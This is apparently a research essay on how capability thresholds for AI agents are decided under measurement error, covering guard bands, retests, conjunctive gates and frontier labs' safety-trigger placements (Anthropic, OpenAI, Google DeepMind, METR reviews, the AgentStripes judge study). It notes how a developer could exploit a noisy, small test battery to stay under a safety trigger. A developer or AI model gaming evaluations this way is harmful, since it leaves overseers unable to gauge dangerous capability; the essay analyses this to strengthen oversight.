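With enough scales, virtually everyone who passes all the thresholds is unreliably classified. With nine uncorrelated scales, 44% of the people who pass have at least one score within 0.2 standard deviations of its threshold, compared with 6% for a single scale. Kroc and Olvera Astivia extend this claim to virtually everyone, including those who fail. That is too strong, because a candidate who clearly fails one threshold reliably fails overall, whatever the other scores are.

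They advise setting thresholds jointly. In the example, 84% of candidates pass a single scale. For the same share to pass all nine scales, if the scales are uncorrelated, a designer would have to lower each threshold from 1 to about 2.1 standard deviations below the average.

### The worst of several batteries

Under the rule in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, only an agent's worst battery in each family counts, so an agent can't qualify through one convenient battery. In theory, a battery score is an average over all possible draws of tasks and random seeds, so luck doesn't affect the lowest score. But an assessor can only estimate these scores, and the lowest of several estimates is usually low partly because of bad luck.

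The paper contains no data, but we can use the normal distribution to calculate how much this matters. Suppose an agent has a true score of 0.54 on every battery in a family, the family's threshold is 0.50, and the errors in the estimated scores are independent, each with a standard error of 0.03.

| Batteries in the family | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate, in standard errors | Average family score | Chance of passing |
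|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.540 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.523 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.515 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.505 | 62% |

The agent is equally good in every row, but its measured score falls as the assessor uses more batteries. A laboratory with five batteries would rate it lower than one with two. This bias is largest when the agent does equally well on every battery. With two batteries and true scores of 0.54 and 0.64, the first battery almost always gives the lower measured score, so the bias nearly disappears.

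An assessor can remove most of the bias by testing in two rounds. The first round identifies the worst battery, and the score comes only from new runs on that battery in the second. If the first round identified the wrong battery because of bad luck, the final score may be slightly too high, but the unlucky first-round results don't lower it.

Worst-case scoring also multiplies the thresholds. Requiring the worst of three batteries to pass in each of five families is the same as requiring fifteen passes. An agent two standard errors above the threshold on all fifteen would pass them all 71% of the time. If the assessor also repeated the whole set under each of two changes to the batteries or the environment, to check robustness, the agent would need 45 passes and would get them all only 36% of the time.

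### Thresholds inside a score

Generality in the AAI scale counts the families that reach their own thresholds, so with ten families and anchors of 0 and 1 it can only move in steps of 0.1. Self-Improving's 0.36 is an average over 100 artificial runs. In a single assessment the agent would score 0.3 or 0.4, or perhaps 0.2, and a score of 0.2 is too low for AAI-2. One family crossing its threshold changes the score by more than the agent's margin of 0.06.

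The bell curve in the earlier calculation therefore fits this axis poorly. The variation in an agent's score depends on how many families are close to their thresholds. An agent whose true quality is far above the threshold in three families and far below it in the other seven will score 0.3 every time. If its true quality in those three families is only one standard error above the thresholds, it will reach 0.3 in 60% of assessments.

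Chance can also inflate an agent's measured generality. If an agent's true quality is one standard error below the threshold in all ten families, its true generality is zero. But its measured quality in each family has a 16% chance of exceeding the threshold, so its measured generality averages 0.16 and reaches the 0.3 required for AAI-2 in 20% of assessments.

This makes the agent's true score ambiguous. Averaging the generality score over infinitely many assessments gives 0.16, but averaging the quality within each family before applying the thresholds gives 0. The second number is closer to the intended meaning of "covered". An assessor can estimate it by running every task several times and averaging the results before deciding which families count. Chojecki also asks assessors to publish results for each family, which would at least show readers how many families scored close to a threshold.

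Tool economy and economic throughput also contain thresholds, because they count tasks that reach a target quality. An agent whose work scores 0.79 against a target of 0.80 gets no credit. These jumps mostly average out over hundreds of tasks, but not over ten families.

### Should a strength make up for a weakness?

Some weaknesses make an agent's other strengths useless. An arithmetic mean can't reflect this because it treats its components as perfect substitutes at a constant rate, as Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) point out in *Step 6*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's research centre. The agent Self-Improving has nine axis scores that average 0.47, and the nine AAI-2 thresholds average 0.40. If its memory score fell from 0.51 to 0.10, its average would still be 0.43. A compensatory gate at 0.40 would admit the agent, although it could hardly manage a project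 that lasts for weeks.

Safety is the clearest case for a hard minimum. In Chojecki's version for robots, one critical incident reduces the safety score to zero, however many tasks the robot completes. But a hard minimum has to be consistent with the rest of the scale, and his AAI-2 gate for robots conflicts with his default safety formula. The gate allows one minor incident per 100 hours, while the formula gives a robot with that record a safety score of zero. Its embodiment score is then also zero, and the gate requires 0.60.

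Luck can also affect whether a system meets a hard minimum. AAI-4 requires a robot to work for at least 500 hours without a major or critical incident. A robot that averages one such incident every 500 hours has a 37% chance of completing 500 hours without one.

Requiring several thresholds at once can place a capable agent too low. This is the safer error when a company uses levels to decide which agents it can trust to work alone, because the company loses some time and money. It is the more serious error when a regulator uses levels as a warning of dangerous capabilities.

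Applying every threshold to measured scores also isn't the most accurate way to find qualified candidates, even if everyone agrees that a qualified candidate's true scores must meet every threshold. Frederic Lord, a specialist in test theory, published this result in 1962, and Yocarini (2019) cites it in *Testing in Higher Education*. For example, suppose two axes both have a threshold of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.03, and nothing else is known about the agents. An agent that scores 0.51 on both axes passes with a 40% chance that both true scores meet the threshold, while an agent that scores 0.495 and 0.80 fails with a 43% chance.

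Yocarini compared the rules in a simulation modelled on the grades of 821 psychology students in Rotterdam. Each simulated student took 8 or 12 tests, graded from 1 to 10. Yocarini varied the reliability of the tests, the correlations between them and the number of retakes. The rules below require a 6.0, and the figures are averages over all conditions.

| Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All decisions that are wrong |
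|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 6.0 | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| Average of 6.0, no test below 4.0 | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| Average of 6.0, no test below 5.0 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| At least 6.0 on every test | 37% | 14% | 17% |

The simulation compares each rule's decisions with those the same rule would make from true grades, so the 3% in the first row doesn't mean that the averaging rule identifies students with gaps in their knowledge. Retakes also account for some of the passes by unqualified students. Still, the conjunctive rule rejects far more qualified students than the averaging rule, which passes far more unqualified ones.

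The total error rate is a poor guide by itself. With a required grade of 6.5, only 10% of decisions were wrong under the conjunctive rule, compared with 23% when the average was used. But very few students truly deserved a 6.5 on every test. The conjunctive rule rejected 42% of those who did, and only 44% of the students it passed were qualified.

Compensatory rules also involve arbitrary choices, because someone has to set the weights. *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* found that a compensatory rule is most efficient when its weights suit both the size of the effects and the correlation between them. When a treatment affected only one outcome, looking at that outcome alone was more efficient.

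The choice of anchors can also affect rankings. Tofallis warns in *Add or Multiply?* that when component scores are added, different ways of rescaling them can produce markedly different rankings. He recommends multiplying them instead, which preserves the rankings if rescaling only divides each score by a constant. Chojecki multiplies the scores in a geometric mean, but he also subtracts the low anchor when rescaling, so his rankings can still change. A conjunctive rule avoids the problem, provided the designer rescales each threshold along with its axis.

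A compromise is to combine an average with a few minimum scores. For AAI-2, the gate could require an average of at least 0.40 and a score of at least 0.40 on each of planning, memory and tool economy. With independent standard errors of 0.03, Self-Improving would pass more than 99.9% of the time instead of 22%, and the version with a memory score of 0.10 would almost never pass.

Yocarini's results suggest keeping such minimums few and low. The mixed rule with a minimum of 5.0 on every test made the most errors of the four rules, probably because many students' weakest grades were close to 5.0. Yocarini also advises letting a high grade offset a low one only between closely related courses. For agents, a high planning score could perhaps make up for a low score on tool economy, but not for a low score on safety. An agent whose true memory score is exactly 0.40 would still pass the compromise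 gate only about half the time.

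## How borderline results are decided

Suppose an agent scores 52% against a threshold of 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The assessor can promote the agent, refuse, call the result undetermined or test again. Inspectors face the same choice when they check a voltmeter or a sample of waste water against a legal limit. Their standard guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106; International Organization of Legal Metrology edition, 2012), bases every verdict on a stated decision rule, which specifies how measurement error affects the outcome. The assessor has to choose the rule before the test, because choosing it after seeing the 52% would also decide the result.

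### Passing on the estimate

The simplest rule compares the measured score with the threshold and ignores measurement error. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because the maker and the user of a product share the consequences of wrong decisions. If the measured score is very close to the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%.

Inspectors therefore usually combine simple acceptance with a limit on measurement uncertainty. In one of the guide's examples, an inspector may approve a measuring instrument based on its estimated error only if twice the standard uncertainty of that estimate is at most a third of the largest error allowed. A capability scale could accept a placement only if the score's standard error is at most 1.5 points, which takes about 1,100 independent tasks when the score is near 50%. An agent exactly at the threshold would still pass half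 the time, but only agents within about 2.5 points of it would face more than a 5% risk of a wrong placement.

Some electrical testing laboratories don't calculate measurement uncertainty. They control their instruments, temperature, humidity and staff training, and assume that the remaining error is negligible. This would be risky for agents, since Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of up to 6 points between runs of the same agent on the same tasks.

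### Guard bands

A *guard band* is a margin between the threshold and the score at which the verdict changes. If false promotion is the error to avoid, the agent passes only when its measured score is at least *c* + *k* × SE, where *c* is the threshold and *k* sets the width of the band. Its chance of passing is then

P(pass) = Φ((*T* − *c*)/SE − *k*).

With *k* = 1.645, an agent whose true score is exactly at the threshold passes 5% of the time, but one whose true score is one standard error above it passes only about 26% of the time. The pass rate rises to 64% at two standard errors above the threshold and 95% at 3.3.

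On 100 independent tasks with a threshold of 50%, this guard band raises the required score to 58.2%, so an agent must solve at least 59 tasks. The agent with a true score of 52% would pass about one assessment in ten, and only agents with a true score of at least 66% would pass reliably. With 1,600 tasks, the band shrinks to 2.1 points, and a true score of 54% is enough to pass reliably.

Industrial standards often use a band of two standard errors, which keeps the risk of accepting a faulty item at 2.3% or less. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, includes an equivalent rule among its examples. The laboratory sets a maximum probability of false acceptance and accepts an item only if the probability of false acceptance for that item is no higher.

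Police use a guard band when they fine drivers. In an example from OIML, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, the police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is about 107 km/h or more. A laboratory also uses a guard band when it tests for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not give to their animals but that some animals produce naturally. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only from 2.37. It estimated its standard deviation, 0.20, from only ten samples, so it multiplied that figure by 1.83 instead of 1.645 to allow for error in the estimate. An assessor who estimates an agent's standard error from ten runs should also use the larger multiplier.

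A guard band can also lie below the threshold. The assessor then places an agent at the level unless its measured score is more than 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. An agent whose true score is exactly at the threshold will miss the level only 5% of the time, but one whose true score is one standard error below it will be placed at the level 74% of the time.

The table compares these rules with several kinds of retesting. It assumes independent errors that follow a bell curve.

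| Rule | 1 SE below the threshold | At the threshold | 1 SE above | 2 SE above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the estimate | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Guard band above the threshold | 0.4% | 5% | 26% | 64% |
| Guard band below the threshold | 74% | 95% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Two passes in a row | 2.5% | 25% | 71% | 96% |
| At least one pass in five tries | 58% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass on the average of five assessments | 1.3% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

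### Which mistake costs more

When a company advertises its agent as "AAI-3", placing it too high is a worse mistake than placing it too low, so the band belongs above the threshold. The band belongs below a safety trigger, a threshold beyond which a developer must add protections, because missing a dangerous capability is the worse mistake there.

The width of the band follows from how much more one mistake costs than the other. Let *P* be the probability that the agent's true score meets the threshold, given its measured score. If promoting an agent wrongly costs *A* and holding it back wrongly costs *B*, the expected cost of promotion is (1 − *P*)*A* and the expected cost of refusal is *PB*. Promotion is the cheaper choice when

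*P* ≥ *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *P*, the probability that the agent's true score meets the threshold, must be at least 50%, so an agent passes when its estimated score meets the threshold. If false promotion is 19 times as bad, *P* must be at least 95%. When the assessor knows nothing about the agent beyond its score, this requires a score at least 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. If missing a capability is 19 times as bad, the trigger should apply once *P* reaches 5%, which corresponds to a score 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. Few people could say whether the right ratio is 10 or 40, but choosing a band implies a ratio. The industrial band of two standard errors implies a ratio of about 43.

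The position of the band also determines who benefits from a noisy test. A developer that has to show its agent is clearly above a threshold will want more tasks, because they make the band narrower. But if protections apply only once a model is clearly above a safety threshold, a developer that wants to avoid them benefits from a small battery with a large standard error. If the band is below the threshold instead, the same developer has to run enough tests to show that the model is safe.

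When a gate has several thresholds, a 5% band on each axis is enough for a claim of achievement, because extra thresholds can only make false promotion rarer. For a safety trigger that requires several abilities at once, an assessor can clear a model by showing that it lacks any one of them. With 5% bands on three abilities, a model exactly at all three thresholds has a 14% chance of scoring low enough on at least one to be cleared. The assessor must either widen the bands or decide before the test which ability will count.

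### Undetermined results

With a guard band on each side of the threshold, the assessor can report a pass, a fail or an undetermined result. An agent exactly at the threshold is undetermined 90% of the time. An agent one standard error above it is undetermined 74% of the time, passes 26% of the time and almost never fails. OIML illustrates such a case with a diagram of a 95% interval that extends past a limit, labelled "Conformity cannot be decided". *AgentStripes* also allows undetermined results.

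Reporting a borderline agent as "undetermined" is honest, but people are likely to argue about these agents, and someone still has to decide what happens to them. If the rule has no default, a developer can treat "undetermined" as below a safety threshold while a regulator treats it as above.

Kiwa, a testing and certification company, keeps two verdicts, pass and fail, but flags doubtful passes. A result that is inside the limit by less than its uncertainty is marked "Accepted*", while a result outside the limit fails, even if the uncertainty could account for the difference. The asterisk takes no effort to add, but it can easily be lost when someone copies the result into a sales brochure.

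An assessor can also publish the probability itself. In OIML's example, engine oil must have a viscosity between 12.5 and 16.3, and a sample measures 13.6 with a standard uncertainty of 1.8. The probability that the oil meets the specification is 66%. The agent that solved 52 of 100 tasks has about the same probability of belonging above the 50% threshold, if nothing else is known about it. The assessor could report this as "Level 2, probability 66%", which is harder to misread than "Level 2" alone.

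### Retests and runs of passes

Retesting makes an agent below the threshold more likely to pass if one pass is enough, and less likely if the assessor averages all the results. An agent whose true score is one standard error below the threshold passes a single assessment 16% of the time. It passes at least one of five independent assessments about 58% of the time, but the average of the five results meets the threshold only 1.3% of the time.

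A guard band doesn't solve this by itself. An agent exactly at the threshold has a 23% chance of clearing a 5% band at least once in five tries. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a band 2.3 standard errors wide instead of 1.645. The assessor therefore needs to know how many times the agent was tested, which is difficult if a developer tests it privately and publishes only the pass.

Retesting only the agents that fail has the same effect on a smaller scale. With one retest, the agent below the threshold passes 29% of the time. A fairer rule is to retest every agent whose score is within a fixed distance of the threshold, on either side, and base the verdict on all of that agent's results.

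Some rules require two passes in a row. An agent exactly at the threshold then passes 25% of the time, and one a standard error above it passes 71% of the time. Averaging the two scores is slightly more informative. If the band is set so that an agent at the threshold still passes 25% of the time, one a standard error above passes 77% of the time. But requiring a pass at each of two laboratories can reveal problems specific to one of them, such as its memory limits or a faulty grader, which averaging scores from a single laboratory can't.

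A rule of consecutive passes also needs a limit on the number of attempts. An agent at the threshold that takes ten assessments has an 86% chance of passing two in a row at some point. Chojecki's gate for AAI-2, which requires a positive rate of self-improvement for seven consecutive days, has the same problem. Suppose an agent isn't improving, and each day's estimate is independently as likely to be positive as negative. The agent has a 1 in 128 chance of passing in a given week, but a 9.5% chance of getting seven positive estimates in a row at some point in a month.

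METR's example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting autonomously includes a rule for close results. The evaluator runs every task once and calculates a 95% interval for the score. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold or treats the model as above it.

The protocol calls for a correction for early stopping, because every new interval is another chance to clear the model by luck. A model exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of being wrongly cleared by the first 95% interval. If the evaluator checks after each of five equal batches of results, the chance of wrongly clearing it at least once rises to about 7%. Extending each interval 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96 would bring the risk back to 2.5%.

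More runs won't always settle the question, because the error from the choice of tasks remains. If that error alone is 4.4 points, as in the earlier example of 100 tasks, more runs can't place a model that scores 45% clearly below 50%. The evaluator would have to write new tasks or treat the model as above the threshold.

### Margins for what the test misses

A guard band covers random error in the score, but not the possibility that the evaluators used the model badly or that the model will improve after the test. METR's protocol therefore raises the measured score before comparing it with a threshold, to allow for abilities that better prompts, better tools or more training might bring out.

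The score in this protocol is a time horizon, but METR calculates it differently from its later horizons. It sorts tasks into seven difficulty levels, with tasks in each level four times as long as those in the level before, and adds up the model's average success rate on each level to get *L*. The horizon is 4^*L* minutes. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the other two has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

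METR offers a one-hour horizon as a very conservative limit. It considers a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% unlikely for a model below that limit, even if the developer then scales the model up fourfold. Because the scale is exponential, a guard band divides the limit by a factor instead of subtracting a fixed number of minutes. If *L* had a standard error of 0.2, a band of 1.645 standard errors would reduce the limit from 60 minutes to 38. METR accepts such caution because crossing the limit can lead to a pause for better tests, which is less burdensome than full protections.

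Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to give early warning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines these levels as those at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the first cybersecurity level but had not reached the level itself. The alert meant that a revised model might reach it within months.

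Suppose the critical threshold is 50%, scores rise by 2 points a month, the next test is three months away, and the standard error is 2 points. The margin would be 6 points for growth plus 3.3 for measurement error, so the alert threshold should be about 41%.

Developers can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk and applying a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in a model after the assessment, tests that fail to show its full ability, and protections that people get around.

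These are the right things to allow for, but the Code gives no number or formula for the margin. One developer could choose 2 points and another 15, and both could call their choice appropriate. Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept to its margin only if it publishes the margin with the score.

### Anthropic's research benchmarks

Anthropic's policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher. No benchmark measures this directly, so Anthropic set numerical thresholds on a group of research tasks that included training a language model and writing a compiler. Anthropic used these numerical thresholds only to rule out the capability, so a model that reached them needed a closer look.

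According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the model had "just barely reached" these thresholds. The company then surveyed 18 employees who used the model intensively, and none believed it could fully automate a junior research or engineering job. It also judged that the model would lose its way over several weeks of independent work and lacked a junior researcher's ability to collaborate. After one internal team had written a report and another had criticised it, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Opus 4.5 was below AI R&D-4.

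The conclusion was probably correct, since completing short, well-defined tasks is much easier than holding down a job. But the survey is weaker evidence for it than the unanimous result suggests. The 18 employees were judging their own employer's product, and even if they had been a random sample, as many as 15% of such users could have disagreed without any of them being in the sample.

The larger problem is that Anthropic had a number for the first stage but not for the second. A laboratory that finds a suspicious nandrolone level runs a confirmation test that has its own limit. Anthropic had no published rule for how many of the 18 had to say yes, or for how to weigh their answers against the benchmarks, so the numerical gate could settle only clear cases.

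One of the company's two precautions was to count the highest score achieved by any version of the model from different points in training. The highest of several scores tends to be too high, just as the lowest result from several test batteries tends to be too low, so Opus 4.5 may have reached some of the thresholds through luck. For a safety trigger, it is better to overestimate a model's capability than to underestimate it.

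The second precaution made the verdict less important. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required stronger security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written argument that the risk from the model pursuing its own goals was acceptable. Anthropic promised to write such an argument for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid "difficult calls about edge cases", and did so for Claude Opus 4.6. Treating every close case as above the threshold is reasonable when the extra protections are practical, though it does not settle the model's level.

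In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written shortly after the model's release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the placement of Opus 4.6 but thought the process behind it was failing. METR, an outside evaluator, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research.

### An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2

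By July 2026 Anthropic had replaced AI R&D-4 with a new threshold. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole meets it if it sees, or expects to see, its models improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

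The first verdicts were negative. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the 1 September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that acceleration was in line with current trends and again did not report the sustained doubling that the threshold requires.

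METR, which saw the unredacted risk report, was less sure. It found that the public version understated the acceleration and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

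By the autumn the estimates were even harder to place. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces them from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9 once the data included unreleased internal models. The last figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate compares the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 with their earlier growth.

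Whether this number, taken alone, meets a threshold of 2 depends entirely on the decision rule. It falls short if the rule uses the estimate of 1.9, and also if the rule requires clear proof of acceleration, because the interval starts at 1.5. A rule with three outcomes gives "undetermined". Under METR's own protocol for dangerous capabilities, the company would have to treat the threshold as met, because the interval extends well above 2. If the interval is the only evidence and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true factor is at least 2 is about 40%, which is far too high to ignore when the threshold is a safety trigger.

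The baseline matters as much as the interval. If AI had already sped up research by 10% in the earlier period, the factor relative to research without AI would be about 2.1. An average over the past year can also hide a rising pace, since a factor that climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 would average 1.9. But the scores seem to fit a steady climb poorly. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* shows the line through them bending once, around October 2025, and then running about twice as steeply. It also gives a wider overall range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, and cites METR's best guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

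In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Colleagues who leaned the other way were judging the position in July, while she was writing in November, so their views don't necessarily conflict.

According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

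*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the verdict on the model. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the second route was about the pace of improvement across models, so it is odd to ask whether any single model has met it.

There is good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research has happened, and a company that waits for a clear trend will add its protections too late. An expectation provides a margin of time, as Google's alert threshold does, but the margin has no stated width, unlike a guard band. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

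The biological threshold is even less definite. On 1 September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, the company's level for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz asks what number would have put Mythos 5.2 over the biological threshold, and without an answer nobody can tell how close the model came.

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

OpenAI defines its cybersecurity levels in words, by the harm a model could enable. It has twice decided a close case by asking whether it could rule out the higher level. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI treated that coding model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had launched a model at that level.

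The next case was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later.

The phrase "cannot rule out" sets a guard band below the threshold in words rather than numbers. It requires evidence that a model is below the threshold, which is the right burden of proof for a safety trigger, and in August OpenAI added controls before it had settled the placement. But the phrase doesn't specify a probability. One evaluator might say it cannot rule out a level when the probability is 1%, and another only when it reaches 20%, so the first would apply the precaution to many more models.

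### What an outsider could recompute

None of these placements can be derived in full from published numbers. The table sets out how far an outsider could get.

| Placement | What decided it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 below its autonomy threshold (2025) | Evidence that included internal material | Only part of the case |
| Claude Opus 4.5 below AI R&D-4 (2025) | Benchmarks, then a survey and judgement | Whether the published scores reached the thresholds |
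| Gemini 2.5 Pro past an alert threshold (2025) | Test results and a view of the next few months | The published test results |
| GPT-5.3-Codex at High (2026) | Precaution | No calculation leads to the level |
| GPT-6 Astra at Critical (2026) | OpenAI's judgement | No calculation leads to the level |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration (2026) | Expectations about future models | METR's estimate and interval, but not the forecasts |

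When METR reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4, it privately received some of the internal evidence. Such access lets one outside organisation check a placement, but everyone else has to trust both the reviewer and the developer.

The placement of Opus 4.5 comes closest to being reproducible. A reader can compare its scores with the thresholds and confirm that the scores alone could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. But nobody outside the company can rerun the internal test suites, and the same scores would have been consistent with either verdict at the second stage.

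In the acceleration case, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The concern about other developers is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the decision rule. Anthropic could publish how sure it has to be that acceleration is below two without revealing how it trains its models. Readers could then apply that rule to METR's figure of 1.9 and its interval.

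## Whether repeated assessments give the same level

Nobody can assess the same agents twice on Chojecki's scale until someone supplies its missing test battery. A team at the Indian company Algen.AI has assessed 30 publicly available agents twice on its own scale, *AgentStripes*.

Their scale rates how well a release of an agent is engineered, not how much the agent can do. A weak agent can reach a high level if its safeguards are good and well tested. The results are still relevant to capability scales, since assessors using either kind of scale have to collect evidence, grade it and compare the grades with thresholds.

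### How a release earns its stripes

*AgentStripes* has eight levels, from 0 to 7 "stripes". An assessor gives each of 40 engineering capabilities, grouped into 12 areas, a rating *r* from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Examples of these capabilities are limiting the steps or spending in a run and requiring a person's approval before actions with real-world effects. The assessor separately records how good the evidence for each rating is, which determines a credit *e*.

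| Evidence for the rating | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could show) |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| Tests in the assessor's sandbox, or independent tests | 1.00 |

A capability earns (*r*/3) × *e*. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation therefore earns 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for an adequate one that the judges can see in the code. The score is 100 times the weighted average of these results, with weights of 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much harm a weakness could cause. Each full 12.5 points earns one stripe, so a score of 40 earns three.

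Three gates can then hold the release at a lower level:

- The basics gate holds it at 0 stripes if its stated purpose, its instructions for running, its tool descriptions or its protection of passwords and keys is rated below 1.
- The safety gate holds it at 1 stripe if any of up to six important safeguards is rated below 2.
- The demonstration gate holds it at 2 stripes unless someone has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs. Higher levels need stronger evidence, and the seventh needs independent tests.

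On this scale, high ratings can offset low ones in the total score, but a release must also meet every minimum requirement for a level. A release with 40 points and one important safeguard rated 1 therefore gets one stripe instead of three.

A program compiles a dossier of up to 90,000 characters from the release's documentation, configuration and code. It includes at most 6,000 characters of the README, the introductory file that usually explains how to run the software. Three language-model judges then rate each capability and quote their evidence, and another program checks that the quoted text exists. The median becomes the rating if at least two judges' ratings pass these checks. Judges must abstain if the relevant code could be in a file they haven't seen. If abstentions leave a gate undecided, the assessor reports a range of levels and uses the lower end as the headline level.

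The developers didn't run the 30 agents, so none could get more than two stripes. Eighteen received a definite level, 17 of them at one stripe and one at two. The other 12 were undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. Whenever a gate capability had no rating, the abstaining judges named something that was in the release but missing from the dossier, such as the file that sets the step limit.

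### Same evidence, different evidence

The developers then compared the levels from different panels of judges.

| Comparison | Matching headline levels | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New panel, same dossiers | 27 of 30 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.00) |
| New panel, same dossiers, a smaller test | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| New panel, different dossiers for most releases | 11 of 22 | 0.09 (−0.24 to 0.42) |

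Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In the first comparison, one panel placed 9, 20 and 1 releases at zero, one and two stripes, and the other placed 10, 19 and 1. If the panels had assigned these levels at random, they would have agreed on (9 × 10 + 20 × 19 + 1 × 1)/30², or 52%, of the releases. They agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.79. When the dossiers changed, the panels agreed no more often than expected by chance.

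The 27 matches are less impressive than they look, because the headline figure includes nine undetermined releases counted as zeros. Both panels received the same incomplete dossiers and often abstained on the same capabilities, so some of their agreement was about what was missing. Matching on the definite levels alone would also have been easy, because two panels that each put 17 of 18 releases at one stripe and chose the exception at random would agree on about 90% of them.

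When the panels used different dossiers, agreement on individual ratings fell much less than agreement on levels. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure suited to ordered ratings, was 0.89 with the same dossiers and 0.81 with different ones. But alpha leaves out capabilities that only one panel could rate. With different dossiers, 13% of the ratings compared were missing for one of the two panels, against 5% in the smaller test with the same dossiers. One missing rating in the basics gate is enough to reduce the headline from one stripe to zero.

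### The rules that decided the levels

Eighteen of the 30 releases would have earned three stripes on score alone. The safety gate set the limit for 20 releases, the basics gate for eight and the demonstration gate for one, so only one release's level depended on its score. The developers randomly varied the credits, weights and stripe width 2,000 times, and no trial changed more than one final level. Lowering the safety threshold from 2 to 1 changed 13 levels, and raising the basics threshold from 1 to 2 changed nine.

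Some of these influential ratings were unreliable. If one judge found that a release failed to isolate the code it runs, another judge agreed about 88% of the time. The figure was 25% for failures that the software hides from its user and 42% for failures to keep untrusted text apart from instructions. Nine of the releases at one stripe were there because of a single safeguard rated too low, so one disputed rating could change a release's stripe.

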